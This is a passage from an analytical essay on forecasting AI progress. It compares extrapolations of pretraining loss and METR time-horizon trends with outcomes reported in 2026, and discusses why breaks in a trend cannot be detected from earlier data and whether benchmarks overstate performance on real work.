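where a is the slope on log compute, g_C is the yearly growth in log compute and g_A is the yearly growth in log algorithmic efficiency. A forecast over compute needs a stable a and an unchanged recipe. A forecast over time needs the whole product to stay stable, including the company's spending and the pace of its research.

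The trend in loss over time can break even when the scaling law stays the same. Suppose a is 0.1 per factor of ten, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. The excess loss then falls by 22% a year. If the company stops scaling compute for two years but keeps improving its algorithms, the decline slows to about 10% a year. If it then makes up all the missed compute growth in the third year, the excess loss falls by 41% in that year.

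OpenAI's pretraining loss may have started falling faster in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two line segments to the losses of 13 of the company's models. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the old line nine months past the break would have been too high by 0.10.

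gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, a forecast over compute could have predicted part of the drop, if the forecaster knew the company's plans. A forecast over time would have missed it, and extending the new line could overestimate future progress once the backlog is used up.

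Two indices of capability don't show the break seen in loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, even a correct forecast of pretraining loss could lead to a wrong forecast of capability.

### Forecasts and outcomes

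Most of the recent forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts for the end of 2026 with results available by October.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
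| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of 6 hours still looked on track, but his revenue forecast may prove too high. Among the groups he reviewed, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

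One reason he gives is closely related to shrinkage. Progress had sped up in 2024, which Epoch AI, a research group, links to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends. A moderate penalty on the change in slope would do the same. The faster trend continued, so the pace he had forecast was too slow.

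Cotra's January 2026 forecast followed similar reasoning. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, counted from mid-January, it would reach 17 hours by the end of the year. At the 135-day doubling time that ryan_greenblatt estimated for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), it would reach 30 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

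By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and raised her estimate for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, partly because the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a human more than eight hours.

The measured horizon alone was weaker evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the trend at 50% success and roughly on the trend at 80%. Extending the 12-hour estimate from early February gives 38 hours by the end of the year at the slower pace and 65 at the faster one. Starting from the ends of METR's interval instead gives a range of 17 to over 350 hours. Changing the penalty for the trend line could not remove that uncertainty,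 because it comes from the latest data point.

METR's original suite can't settle the matter. Since May 2026, METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Cotra's original median is above that threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

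Some earlier forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the superexponential curve in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Models did not reach three hours until April 2026. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw a reasonable case for a 50% horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes.

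Many of the forecasts in this record that proved too slow depended on the same question, whether the faster trend would last, so they provide far fewer than a dozen independent tests. The record therefore doesn't show that forecasters should always pick the steeper line. A forecast halfway between two equally likely trends will look wrong whichever one continues, even if it has the lowest expected squared error. The forecaster can do better by giving an interval wide enough to include both trends.

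### Why earlier data can't reveal a break

In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR's main estimate was that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

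The result also depends on the analyst's choices. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. dprkay found that a jump in capability with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fitted quite well. METR had more evidence than these scores, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with research.

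The result surprised even forecasters who expected rapid progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret it as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. That model explicitly represents AI speeding up AI research rather than simply extending a trend line.

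No check on the data up to October 2025 could have revealed the change. Suppose two worlds have the same results up to that month, but the pace of progress then doubles in only one of them. Leave-one-out error, forward hold-outs and the best penalty are all calculated from those results, so they would be the same in both worlds. Any rule that gave a warning in the first world would also give a false alarm in the second. The inability of leave-one-out checks to measure error beyond the data is a special case of this. A forecaster who extended the old trend for a year would have predicted about half the progress that occurred, however well the line had done on its checks.

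Evidence from outside the series can still help. A sharp rise in how much research AI does, or a plan to train with far more compute, might have distinguished the two worlds in advance. Past breaks can also help set the width of the error bars, though two or three breaks give only a rough idea of how often to expect another.

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of predicting when AI could replace a company's human AI researchers. Nearly all of these methods extend a trend over time.

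| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The simplest methods give later dates, partly because they leave out the effect of further automation. That effect could be real, but the short period since the acceleration began provides little data for estimating it. The methods therefore differ by more than a year mostly because they make different assumptions, and cross-validation on the same history can't show which assumptions are right.

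### Benchmark trends and real work

Another objection is that the benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons derived from benchmarks with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. With the benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, the ratios were 133 and 177, which imply real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

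Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can score as a success or failure, while real work is messier. METR largely agrees that the two differ. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Its newer evaluations also support this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful.

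A trend can forecast the pace of progress even if its level is wrong. If real-world horizons were always one thirty-third of the measured ones, both would double at the same rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, at different levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time, but this was not tested.

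Naam lists three objections from critics: that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some real tasks may be impossible. The third could matter a lot, because success falls gradually with task length. METR's corrected fit for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. If 10% of real requests were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with the same slope, that would cut the measured 80% horizon by a factor of about 3. If 17.5% were impossible, the factor would be 33, which is as large as Naam's entire gap for OpenAI.

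But a fixed share of impossible tasks would reduce every horizon on such a curve by the same factor, so it can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that difference persists, the benchmark trend will overestimate how fast models improve at real work, as well as how capable they are at it.
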